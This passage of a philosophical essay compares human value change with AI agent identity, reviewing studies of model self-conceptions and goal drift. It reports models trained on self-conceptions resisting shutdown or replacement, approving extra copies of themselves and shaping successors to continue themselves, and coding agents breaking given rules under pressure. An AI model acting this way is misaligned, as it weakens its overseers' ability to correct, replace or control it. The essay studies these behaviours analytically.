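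Beck concludes that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise. Parfit partly agrees, saying in the essay that his view gives some support to people who think only short-term promises carry moral weight. But Beck's conclusion is too strong, because carrying out an old intention is itself one of the connections Parfit lists. Someone who keeps a promise for thirty years has, in that respect, stayed connected to the person who made it, and people who make long-term promises usually intend to keep them.

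### What a person lives for

Counting connections gives a taste for strong tea the same weight as a devotion to the peasants. The philosopher Bernard Williams singled out what he called *ground projects*, the commitments that give a person a reason to go on living. Most desires cannot do this, because they depend on the assumption that life will continue. A man wants a warm bed tonight, for example, because he will have to sleep somewhere. A ground project is something he wants to be alive for, such as a cause, a craft or raising a child, though he need not think of it that way. Most people have several, so losing one rarely leaves them with nothing to live for.

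A person who loses a ground project and has nothing to replace it may have no reason to go on living. If another project replaces it, the later self has as much reason to live as the earlier one had, but the earlier self may look ahead at that life and see nothing in it worth staying alive for. One of Parfit's examples illustrates this well, though he uses it for another purpose. He imagines that only two things give his life meaning, the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner, and that he is about to fuse with a conservative who hates Wagner. The resulting person would be a tone-deaf floating voter who might live quite contentedly, but Parfit thinks that becoming him could be nearly as bad as dying.

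Williams argued the point using Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has lived for centuries by taking a potion and finally refuses more of it. According to the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, he argued that anyone who lived forever would either become bored or change so much that she lost her identity. The Institute's writer adds that people with ordinary lifespans also run the second risk, since opening oneself to new ideas is enough to create it.

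"Lost her identity" is ambiguous here. If Elina's projects replaced one another slowly, she would be continuous throughout and so, on the psychological view, the same person, but she would have lost the connection between her present concerns and the life ahead of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Rebecca Chan makes this distinction between metaphysical identity and practical identity, which consists of core preferences, life goals and similar traits. Chan applies it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth trying to believe in God. She says that if faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else in the practical sense, the believer's happiness would not benefit the unbeliever.

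This probably goes too far. Suppose a reliable prophet told the young Russian that the landowner would spend his last year in agony. He would feel fear, which is quite different from the pity he might feel for a neighbour with the same fate. Williams himself argued that people fear future pain even if they expect to lose their memories and character first. If the young man has reason to fear the landowner's pain, it is odd to say that the landowner's happiness could not benefit him. Replacing a ground project can remove much of someone's interest in his own future, but apparently not all of it.

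How far the Russian's case resembles a death therefore depends on what else he was living for. If socialism was his only ground project, his plea to his wife was hardly an exaggeration. If he was also living for her and for the children they hoped to have, the older man is still pursuing some of what the younger man lived for. But the fact that a man lives for a project doesn't show that it is really his, since someone whose teachers raised him to revere the Leader may have no other reason to live.

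### Remembering the earlier outlook from within

Two people may lose the same values yet relate very differently to what they used to care about. Schechtman (2001), in *Empathic access*, argues that the two main theories of personal identity, the psychological continuity theory and the narrative theory, overlook this difference. On the narrative theory, roughly, a person's past is hers if it belongs to the life story she tells about herself. Schechtman thinks both theories need a further relation, which she calls empathic access.

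She describes empathic access as an affective remembering of the past "together with its behavioral implications" (quoted in Harrelson 2016, *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge*). The later self must remember the earlier outlook from within and still have some basic sympathy with it. The older Russian might know that he once signed a document to give away his land, and even picture the desk, without recalling why the peasants' hunger had seemed to him more urgent than anything else. Or he might recall exactly how that felt and find that it still made him uneasy when he collected the rents. He has empathic access only in the second case, where the young man's concern still has some effect on what he does.

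Growing up is usually an easy case for this account. Take a woman who at seventeen cared only about playing the drums in her band and at forty-five runs an accountancy firm. Few of her early values have survived. But she remembers what it was like to live from one concert to the next, she doesn't think she was a fool, and she has bought her nephew a drum kit. Schechtman's relation explains why it would be strange to compare her growing up to a death, though a count of her lost connections might suggest the comparison.

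The empathic access view does less well with the earliest years, because almost nobody can remember being two from the inside. If empathic access were strictly necessary for identity, a woman of forty-five would not be the same person as the two-year-old she grew from. Locke's theory had the same trouble with forgotten experiences, and Parfit solved it with overlapping chains. We could likewise say that the woman has access to herself at thirty, who had access to herself at seventeen, and so on back. But a person could then end up wholly estranged from where she started, even though she had empathic access to the previous stage at every step, and empathic access was supposed to rule out such estrangement.

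A convert who despises his former self is a harder case. Imagine a man who used to take part in racist attacks and now works with refugees. He vividly remembers the attacks and how much he enjoyed them, but has no sympathy for the person who enjoyed them. If empathic access is necessary for survival, that person no longer exists, and the man who helps refugees took his place. Yet the convert is ashamed of the attacks in a way that people are not ordinarily ashamed of what strangers do, and this shame makes sense only if he was the attacker.

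Goldie (2011) objects in *Empathy with One's Past* that if empathic access is necessary for identity and survival, profound personal progress through radical change is impossible. A person has improved only if the one who was worse before is the same person who is better now. But the worse he was, the less sympathy he can decently have for his old outlook. So the people we would most want to credit with reforming themselves would not have done so, because they would not have survived the change.

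A defender of Schechtman could say that sympathy need not mean approval. The former attacker may still feel for the frightened, lonely youth who wanted to belong, while condemning what he did in order to belong. Many real converts are probably like this, and on this reading they pass Schechtman's test. But this reading weakens the test, because the landowner also passes whenever he thinks fondly of the idealistic boy he used to be, even while asking his wife to revoke the document. It also doesn't help with a convert who has no sympathy left.

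Another reply to Goldie's objection is that the convert has survived in the ordinary sense and only something important to his earlier self is gone. This seems true and answers the objection, but it means giving up the claim that empathic access is a condition of being the same person. Empathic access is then one of the things people may value in their relation to their past, as Parfit values his memories.

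Harrelson doubts that everyone needs empathic access to their past to remain the same person. A reformed criminal or a recovered addict may talk about his past with great detachment and still understand himself very well. The philosopher Galen Strawson says that he does not feel his remembered past as his own, and complains that on a strong form of Schechtman's view he would not really be a person. Harrelson adds that people can feel solidarity with someone else's past, or with one that never happened, in much the same way as with their own.

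It is also hard to find out whether a later self has such access. Goldie argues that our memories of the past can become infused with what we now think about it, and he rejects the idea that empathy with one's past works like empathy with another person. The former attacker may be unable to recall the excitement of those nights without disgust already in the memory, and the landowner's picture of his youth may already contain an older man's indulgence. Harrelson draws on psychological research to make a similar point about which memories we recall. For example, a woman who has come to think of herself as independent will more readily recall the times when she turned men down. The later self's report of how things used to look is therefore weak evidence, and letters, diaries and the memories of friends may be better guides.

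### Identity and ownership

Schechtman later developed a different theory in her 2014 book *Staying Alive*. Beck, in *The Extreme Claim, Psychological Continuity and the Person Life View*, describes it as a new narrative theory. In this view, a person's unity comes from a whole way of living, which includes her capacities, daily activities and the social practices that surround them. There can then be little doubt that the Russian is still the same person. He lives with the same wife, answers to the same name, and inherits the estates because everyone, himself included, treats him as the heir.

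This agrees with the conclusion from continuity that one man held both sets of values. It therefore makes sense to ask how far his values have moved and whether anything of the old ones remains. Connectedness and ground projects help show how much the change matters to him, and empathic access shows how he still relates to his earlier outlook.

None of these relations shows that the new values are his own. A skilled propagandist who worked slowly enough could preserve all of them while changing someone's values, and the victim might even remember his former doubts fondly. Conversely, a person's life may be badly disrupted while her values remain her own. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, draw on Elyn Saks's memoir of her schizophrenia and argue that her case shows the need to distinguish identity from autonomy, or self-government.

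Some theories of identity take account of how a change came about. Parfit's narrow version, for example, excludes tampering with the brain. *Memory-Modulation*, an article on editing memories, reports that Schechtman has a similar view of deep brain stimulation, a surgical treatment for Parkinson's disease that can alter a patient's character and interests. Schechtman thinks a patient who behaves very differently afterwards is in a way "a different person", because the change did not come from anything the patient had seen, learned or thought about.

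Calling the patient a different person is a poor way to express the natural worry about such a change. If she were literally someone else, the surgeons would have ended one woman's existence and started another's, which would be a grave wrong but not a change in anyone's values. To complain that they put new values into her, we have to assume that she existed before the operation and had values of her own.

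## Whether a changed AI system is still the same agent

When a user complains that "the assistant" has changed its values, it isn't obvious what "the assistant" refers to. A company can run one language model on thousands of machines at once, change it by further training, keep a copy of the old version and restore it if the new one disappoints. A patient who has brain surgery is easier to identify because she has one body.

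### Candidates for the agent

The agent might be a particular set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to any input. It might be one running process, such as the model at work in a single conversation, or a persona, the character that the model presents to users. It might also be a whole model family, including earlier and later versions, or the larger system that engineers build by giving a model memory and tools. Finally, it might be a goal or a set of preferences, whatever system holds them.

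A single event can change some of an AI system's features and leave others intact. Suppose a hospital uses a model to answer patients' letters. The model prefers to give bad news plainly and to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Its maker then retrains it to prefer reassuring patients and settling doubtful cases itself. The retraining shifts many of the weights slightly but preserves most of the model's knowledge. The new version keeps the same name, polite manner and files of past letters.

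| If the agent is | Is it the same agent after the retraining? |
|---|---|
| A set of weights | No, if every number must be the same; yes, if a close resemblance is enough |
| A running process | No; the old process stopped and a new one took over its work |
| A persona | Yes, if the name and manner make the persona; no, if plain speaking was essential to it |
| A model family | Yes; one member of the family has changed |
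| A goal | Yes, if it is still trying to do the same thing for the patients |
| A set of preferences | No; the earlier agent has ended, unless another system still holds the old preferences |
| A model with its memory and tools | Yes, if the files and the rest of the system matter more than the preferences |

If an agent is its preferences, it can never change them, because any change would replace it with another agent. Parfit's young Russian said something like this about his socialism, but not about all his preferences. Equating an agent with its preferences also implies that two systems with the same preferences are one agent, even if two laboratories built them independently. Likewise, if an agent is its goal, it can never change that goal, and two systems with the same goal are one agent. And if an agent must keep exactly the same weights to remain the same agent, every step of training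 produces a new agent, so no model can learn anything by being trained.

To ask whether an agent's values have changed, we therefore need to define the agent so that it can stay the same agent while its values change. We could define it as the model family, but that is very lenient, since the family survives whatever happens to the hospital's model. The natural choice for the hospital is the system that answers its letters, including that system's files and most of its weights. A historian of the company might reasonably choose the family. Either can then ask what happened to the preference for plain speaking.

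### Conversations, characters and rollbacks

Some philosophers link an AI agent's identity to a single conversation. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates this with a website's shopping cart. Different machines may hold the cart at different times, but the shopper deals with one lasting cart. Similarly, a conversation can move between machines, and if the persona stays consistent enough, the user may have been talking to one entity throughout. Jonathan Birch rejects this argument, which he associates with Parfit's view of identity. The comparison doesn't settle the dispute over whether a mind could persist in the same way, because a cart is only a list of goods.

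In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates, including the model as it takes part in a single conversation. On their account, that candidate ends when the model changes, even if the user sees one unbroken conversation. So if the maker switched models halfway through an exchange of letters, the patient would have written to two agents. On Chalmers's view, she might have written to only one if the new model kept up the old persona well enough.

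They also propose two candidates based on personas. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can push a model into a broadly "evil" persona. The agent might then be a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one persona, or all such stretches across that model's conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) remarks that the ordinary notion of an AI surely doesn't include anything like this. It also describes an account on which an AI system persists as long as people can trust it to the same degree in the same contexts. This fits the hospital example fairly well, since a model that stopped referring doubtful cases to doctors would count as a different system. But the account also implies that a repair that made the model more reliable would replace it with a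 different system, which is hard to believe.

Restoring an old version raises a similar problem, because the maker may restore only part of the system. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave a model a written self-description that stressed caution, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The system also stored memories of users who wanted speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated how decisive the answers were, scoring them 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68 percent of the shift remained. The experiment used only five tasks. The memories also recorded what users had asked for, so some of the remaining shift may have been the model simply following those requests. Still, if the agent includes its memory, restoring the description alone does not bring back the earlier agent.

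### Which identities models prefer

A model can also have a view about what it is. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) argues that a change in this view can change the model's behaviour as much as a change of goals would. The paper distinguishes six things a model could take itself to be: its weights, a single conversation, all its running copies together, its lineage, its character, or the model together with its memory, tools and social setting.

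One experiment used seven descriptions of what a model is. One identified the model with its weights and another with its character. The other five were controls, including a paraphrase of the weights description and a version of it with contradictions inserted. Each of 15 models received one description in its system prompt, the instructions that a model gets before a conversation starts. The experimenters then told the model that they might switch its identity, and asked it to rate a switch to each of the seven from −2 to +2, giving its reasons before its ratings.

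On average, models rated the weights description at +0.59, its paraphrase at +0.58 and the character description at +0.58. They rated a purely professional description at −0.02, membership of a research programme at −0.81, a list of rules at −0.96 and the contradictory description at −1.72. The paraphrase result suggests that the models were responding to a description's meaning rather than its wording.

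Another experiment compared the six identities with a minimal prompt that gave only the model's name and called it an AI assistant. Models given the minimal prompt preferred to switch 84 percent of the time, and 11 of 13 liked the character identity best. Models given one of the six identities usually preferred to keep it, rating it between 4.49 and 4.96 out of 5 and making it their first choice 75 to 96 percent of the time. The single-conversation identity was the least attractive to models with the minimal prompt, but models that held it rated it 4.95, almost the same as models with the character identity rated theirs.

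A model's satisfaction with its present identity is poor evidence that the identity is correct, since models are satisfied with almost any sensible description. The preference for character is a little more informative, but companies train their models in how to talk about themselves, and the models may be repeating what they learned. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues also tested how assigned identities affected models on a misalignment task, and showed that a persona trained into a model could direct its own replication into fresh weights. In these experiments, a model's view of itself affected more than how it described itself.

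A follow-up experiment tested whether a description of a model's identity has to make sense for the model to favor it. The experiment added a contradictory version of each of the six identities and collected 29,400 ratings from five models. Every coherent identity scored higher on average than its contradictory counterpart, though no model saw the two side by side. But models that started with a contradictory identity gave it their highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups, and their second highest in the other 12. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this, since they preferred their assigned identity every time. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, though it sometimes defended them as productive tensions. Some of the new versions may have been less contradictory than the original one, which remained the least popular, but a model can still favor a description of itself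 that could not be true.

### Training a model to identify with one thing

A system prompt affects a model only while it is in the model's context. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, instead trained five self-conceptions into five models whose weights are publicly available. A self-conception is what an agent takes "I" to refer to and what it believes would end it. In the five self-conceptions, "I" referred to the weights, the running process (which they call the instance), the model family, the goal, and the preferences, respectively.

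For each self-conception, the researchers used 1,200 short questions and answers. One set taught a model that it was its weights, that anything with exactly those weights was also it, that changing them would produce a different individual, and that it would end when no copy of those weights existed anywhere. Another model checked the answers to confirm that they contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. A model could therefore learn from them what would end it, but not that ending would be bad.

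Hao and Ho then gave the models short written scenarios in which a system that checks records must approve or decline a plan to replace or end one of the five features. In the preferences scenario, the system would get a different set of preferences while its weights, goal and memories stayed the same. Both sets would meet the team's requirements, so the model had no work-related reason to refuse.

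Hao and Ho report that each trained version refused to lose the feature it identified with more often than the original model did, by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preferences. The rates for individual models in their appendix do not support these figures. Averaged over the five models, those rates give rises of about 18 points for weights, 32 for instance and 43 for family, no change for goal and a fall of 6 points for preferences. The published figures are much closer to the gaps between each trained version and the average of the versions with other self-conceptions, which are about 47, 55, 24, 8 and 24 points in the same order.

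The table gives the averages from the appendix, in percent. The last column is the one that bears on the hospital's model.

| Trained to identify with | Refusals to lose that feature, original models | Refusals to lose that feature, after training | Refusals to accept new preferences, after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights | 53 | 71 | 74 |
| Instance | 29 | 62 | 90 |
| Family | 39 | 82 | 41 |
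| Goal | 69 | 69 | 64 |
| Preferences | 97 | 91 | 91 |

The original models already refused new preferences 97 percent of the time, so training could hardly raise the rate. The fall to 91 percent is entirely due to one of them, gpt-oss, which reached a decision in only 12 of 64 trials of this scenario. Among the other versions, models that had learned to identify with their family accepted new preferences more often than not, as we might expect if they regarded the change as something that happened to one member. Models that identified with their weights also became more willing to accept them, though they still refused about three times in four.

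Refusals to lose the other features also fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, which agrees with Hao and Ho's claim that the training redirects resistance rather than simply increasing it. The instance versions, however, also became more reluctant to lose the goal or the family, and they refused new preferences 90 percent of the time, although nothing in their training implied that new preferences would end them.

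In another scenario, the models chose three features to carry over to a second system and ranked them. Versions that identified with their weights ranked the exact weights first about 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the originals. Versions that identified with their preferences ranked preferences first only 5 percent of the time, and included them among the three no more often than the originals did. But the option was about "presentation preferences", which sounds more like formatting choices than values.

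### Copies and successors

Parfit's man on Earth and his Replica on Mars are two agents, however alike they are. Hao and Ho asked the models about a similar case, a second system with the same weights, memories, goal, preferences and tools, running separately. Fewer than 1 percent of the original models' answers called it "me". The figure rose to 70 percent for versions trained to define themselves by their weights, 80 percent for those trained on goal and 83 percent for those trained on preferences. It was 39 percent for versions trained on family, partly because many of them called both systems members of one lineage. It was zero for versions trained to define themselves as a single running instance, since under that definition a separate instance is a different agent.

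These beliefs affected what the models would accept. When the plan was to shut a model down, delete its weights and give its work to an identical system, the four versions whose "I" refers to something that can exist in several places approved 74 to 95 percent of the time. The original models approved 47 percent of the time and the instance versions 11 percent. When the replacement was an unrelated system, approval among the four fell to between 13 and 52 percent. A model that objects to losing its weights may therefore accept being switched off if the same weights exist elsewhere.

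The same four versions also approved making an extra copy of themselves between 42 and 53 percent of the time, though the copy would not help with the task. The originals did so 15 percent of the time, and the instance versions 24 percent. Hao and Ho think this is their most important result for safety, because nobody had trained the models to favor copying themselves. The effect was reversed in one model, Gemma, which gave nearly all of the originals' approvals. It approved copies 69 percent of the time before learning a self-conception and at most 12 percent afterwards.

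In the tests on successors, the model had to imagine building a more capable replacement. The original models almost always chose to make the successor a separate individual that took instructions from the human operator. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences instead chose to train the successor to see itself as their continuation 43 to 48 percent of the time. When the models could change the mix of identity descriptions in the successor's training, all five kinds of trained version increased the share that matched their own in 67 to 88 percent of answers.

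Hao and Ho describe choosing a continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario contains no instruction on this point and leaves the configuration to the model. To test whether a model was trying to continue itself or only to spread its beliefs, they let it choose whether the successor would keep the feature the model identified with and whether to train the successor to identify with that feature. The family, goal and preference versions kept the feature at least 94 percent of the time. But the original models kept their preferences 98 percent of the time, and three models that were also asked about an unrelated system's successor made much the same choices for it. The models may have had a general opinion about how any AI system should be replaced, with no special concern for their own survival.

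All these results come from choices between written options. The models had no tools, and nothing they chose took effect. One of the five models tested also read the answers and recorded the decisions, though it agreed with a human reader 97 percent of the time. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, on a small set of examples, so we don't know how long the effects would last under further training.

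A stronger experiment might show that a system acts to protect what it identifies with, but it wouldn't show what the system is. The young Russian sincerely believed that he would cease to exist if he lost his ideals, but he could have been wrong. Hao and Ho's models learned five incompatible answers about what they are from the same kind of training. If a model now identifies with its weights, then by its own standard it is not the model that began the training, because the training changed those weights. A system's self-conception helps predict which changes it will resist, but whoever judges a change must find other grounds for choosing the system's boundary.

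### A formal test for agents with memory and tools

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) defines the identity of a system made of a model, memory and tools as the set of attributes that stay within a chosen tolerance over a chosen period. If the hospital's model stops preferring plain speech, that preference is no longer part of its identity. Lengthening the period can remove attributes from the set but cannot add any, and the definition does not show whether a lost attribute was important.

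In a later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Perrier and Bennett start from an identity specified in advance. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills might have a name, a role and a rule against paying more than $500 without approval. The underlying model remembers nothing between calls and responds only to its current input, so a rule that is only in storage does not guide it. They therefore call an ingredient of the identity active only when it can affect the next step.

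Suppose the agent's name is active at step one, its role at step two and the rule at step three. An examiner who asks about each in turn may get three correct answers, even though the three were never active together. If the agent pays a bill at step two, the rule doesn't affect the payment because it isn't active until step three.

Perrier and Bennett propose two scores for this, both calculated over short windows of consecutive steps. *Weak persistence* is the share of windows in which each ingredient is active at least once. *Strong persistence* is the share in which all of them are active at the same step, so it can never be higher than weak persistence. If an agent has two ingredients, one active only at even steps and the other only at odd steps, its weak persistence over two-step windows is 100 percent and its strong persistence is zero.

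The distinction is useful because an agent can describe its values well even when they have no influence on what it does. But even strong persistence only requires the ingredients to be present together at some point in the window, which may not be when the agent pays the bill. Checking for them at the moment of action would be safer. The scores also depend on which ingredients are included. The retrained model fails if the hospital lists plain speaking among them, but it can pass if the hospital lists only the name, the role and access to the files.

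## Measuring how far the values have moved

Once we have settled that one agent held both sets of values, and have described them in the same terms, we can ask how important each value was to the agent before and after. Psychologists usually do this with questionnaires. Their three common ways of summarizing the answers can give very different pictures of the same change.

### Three measures of change

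*Rank-order stability* applies to a group of people and one value at a time. Researchers ask everyone how much they care about tradition, for example, ask them again some years later, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of answers. It is close to 1 if the people who cared most about tradition at the start still care most about it at the end, and around 0 if the first answers don't predict the second. *Mean-level change* is the rise or fall in the group's average rating of a value. *Profile stability* is the correlation between one person's ratings of all his values at one time and his ratings at another, so it is high if the values he rated highest at first are still the ones he rates highest.

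Suppose three friends rate the importance of generosity at 5, 4 and 3, and ten years later at 3, 2 and 1. Rank-order stability is perfect because they are still in the same order, but their average has fallen by 2. If their ratings had instead become 3, 4 and 5, the average would be unchanged, but the first and third friends would have swapped places. Both measures describe groups, so the wife of Parfit's Russian needs her husband's profile to judge how much he has changed.

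Imagine that the young man rates four values, and that we can picture two ways he might turn out.

| | Peasants | Marriage | Learning | Comfort | Profile correlation with the young man | Average shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Young man | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | | |
| Older man, first version | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Older man, second version | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The average shift is the average size of the four changes, ignoring their direction. To find the correlation, we subtract each man's average rating from his four ratings. This gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for the young man (call these x) and 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5 for the first older man (call these y). Then

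r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²) = 3 / √(5 × 5) = 0.6.

For the second older man, the subtraction gives the young man's numbers, so the correlation is 1. He cares less about everything, but this measure shows no change. The test for utility functions can't detect this change either, because it ignores any constant added to or subtracted from every number.

The average shift does reflect this kind of fading, but it also depends on how people use the scale. A man who now gives high marks less readily may write 3, 2, 1 and 0 while caring as much as ever. Many researchers guard against this by subtracting each person's average before comparing scores, but that also removes any real fading. A wife who suspects her husband has grown indifferent to everything would do better to check whether he now does less for the peasants, for her and for his own comfort.

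### Studies of human values

Much of the research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, tend to lead to the same behaviour, and values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, to opposite behaviour, for example when a boss asks an employee to do something objectionable.

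*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) measured the values of four groups of people twice. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed young adults for eight years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) followed high-school students, 75 percent of them boys, for three years.

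| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues | 811 high-school students, average age 15 | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Bardi and colleagues | Two groups of British university students, 129 and 119 | 1 year for the first group, 3 months for the second | 0.48 to 0.76 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |
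| Vecchione and colleagues, 2016 | 270 adults aged 20 to 28 | 4 years, then another 4 | Average of 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Vecchione and colleagues, 2026 | 465 high-school students aged 15 to 18 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |

Some of the shortfall from 1 is measurement error. Bardi and colleagues cite earlier studies of people with no particular upheaval in their lives, in which correlations were around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years. Few people's values change much in a month, so we can treat 0.90 as roughly the highest correlation the questionnaires would give if nobody had changed. On that assumption, the two-year correlation for the values themselves is nearer 0.67 (0.60 divided by 0.90).

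The rows of the table are hard to compare. The Australian adults had the lowest correlation, but they answered a different kind of questionnaire, and their ages and circumstances varied more than the students' did. The 2026 study divided Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones, which may be harder to measure reliably. The table is therefore weak evidence that adults' values are less stable than teenagers', or that values settle suddenly at twenty.

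Even a high correlation for a group is weak evidence about a particular member. In the 2016 study, three-quarters of the participants had profile correlations above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. The rest had lower ones, and someone judging a friend doesn't know in advance whether the friend is among them.

Shared values also inflate profile correlations. Most of us rate kindness to those close to us above power over others, so even two strangers' profiles will usually be somewhat alike. To correct for this, researchers can subtract the average person's profile and compare only what is distinctive about each individual. Vecchione and colleagues found that their students' profile stability averaged 0.66 overall but only 0.45 for the distinctive part. The lower figure is the relevant one for judging whether a person has kept the values that set her apart.

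Group averages can hide even more when people change in opposite directions. Bardi and colleagues asked the Australian adults which of 33 life-changing events had happened to them between the two measurements, and scored the events from 20 points for a change of school to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher scores had changed their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so the events accounted for about 6 percent of the differences between people. Age accounted for even less. Of the individual values, only tradition changed reliably more in people with eventful lives, and it did not change in a consistent direction, so the average alone would have shown no change. The researchers suggest that a shock may make some people devout and lead others to give up religion.

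The changes were still fairly orderly. In all four groups, when a value became more important to someone, its neighbours on the circle tended to become slightly more important too, and its opposites less. Careless answers would be unlikely to produce this pattern. In three of the groups, Bardi and colleagues had subtracted each person's average, which guarantees that any rise goes with a fall somewhere else. As they point out, this doesn't determine which values fall. But none of the four groups could have shown a general fading like the second older Russian's. Subtracting the average removes it, and the Australians only chose the most and least important values from short lists, which doesn't show how much they cared overall.

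The changes in these studies are mostly small. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a 2019 review by Schuster and colleagues, covers 25 samples of adults from 19 publications. It reports moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing events, and small changes that rarely matched theoretical predictions. A few experiments suggest that deliberate interventions can change values, but Schuster and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

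Two measurements can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. Bardi and colleagues mention research by Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, who found that people valued security more after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but that its importance later returned to its previous level. A study that measured values before the attacks and again just after would have recorded a change, while one that took its second measurement a few years later might have recorded none.

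The timing of the first measurement also matters. Bardi and other colleagues addressed this problem in a 2014 paper on life transitions that people choose for themselves. After such a transition, people's values may fit their new life because it changed them or because they chose a life that suited their values. A soldier who loves discipline at thirty may have learned to love it in the army, or may have joined because he already loved it. We can't tell which from his present values unless someone also asked him before he enlisted.

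### Predicting and remembering one's own change

Without earlier measurements, an agent's own estimates of how much it has changed or will change are not very reliable. *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, describes six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, participants rated how important ten basic values were to them. Some then rated the same values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

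The researchers compared, for instance, the change that twenty-year-olds expected over the next decade with the change that thirty-year-olds remembered from the last one. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. The gap in values shrank with age but did not disappear. Personality and tastes showed a similar gap. People would pay an average of $129 to hear their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to hear their favourite band from ten years ago today. Parfit's young Russian, who went to a lawyer because he expected his ideals to fade, was unusual in foreseeing such a change.

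Critics have objected that the studies compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. The older participants may also have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson checked this for personality by comparing both groups' answers with the amount of change other researchers had observed, and concluded that mistaken predictions explained at least part of the gap. This check doesn't cover values, where faulty memory may explain more of the gap.

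Another objection is mathematical. Suppose a woman rates ambition at 4 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 5 in ten years. If she has to give one number, her best guess is 4, so her predicted change is zero even though she is certain that her rating will move by a whole point. People who predict no change may therefore know that they will change, but not in which direction.

This objection applies less to the studies of taste, which asked people whether their favourite food or best friend would be different. People can say yes without knowing how it will change. But someone who thinks each of ten favourites has a 40 percent chance of changing should still say that each one will probably stay the same, even though she expects four of them to change. The illusion may therefore be smaller than it looked in 2013. A person's assurance that he will always care about the same things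 is still poor evidence, as is his later memory of how much he used to care.

### Drift within a conversation

Language models are easier to test than people in one respect, because researchers can start the same model from the same point repeatedly and disturb it in only some of the runs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with four models from 2024, each managing a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the model a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Over the next 30 simulated quarters, the model received emails from dissatisfied investors and news of competitors' success. These gave it reasons to pursue the opposing goal, in this case profit, but no order to switch.

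The goal drift score is the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profit scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a reminder that this was the model's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. Arike and colleagues count a negative difference as zero before averaging over the runs, so random variation alone can produce a small positive score, though not one as large as 0.93.

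In a harder version of the test, the model first had to pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions later, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell a few that it should have. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In general, the models were worse at selling the wrong shares than at buying the right ones.

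To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single repeated word-fragment of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then restored the first phase but replaced the model's own replies in it with gibberish. The longer this phase lasted, the worse the models did afterwards, and the ones that had drifted most before tended to do worst. This suggests that the models were copying their own past behaviour, although most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. A model that keeps buying oil shares out of habit has not necessarily come to value profit. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for its goal after the hardest tests, it named something close to profit in a large majority of runs, so the drift affected more than its trades.

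The experiment covered only goals given to the models in a prompt, and Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best of the four. More recently, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an instruction conflicts with something the model learned in training. The researchers gave three models 12 programming tasks in sequence and a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule favoured convenience over security by requiring the models to write passwords directly into the code. In some runs, the code also contained comments arguing against the rule. The researchers ran each set-up ten times with each model and counted violations.

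GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly broke the convenience rule when comments in the code appealed to security, but they rarely broke the opposite rule, which favoured security, when comments appealed to convenience. In another test, a rule required the models to skip a security check to save time, and by the ninth task GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly from a rule that protected privacy, after comments about how useful the raw data would be.

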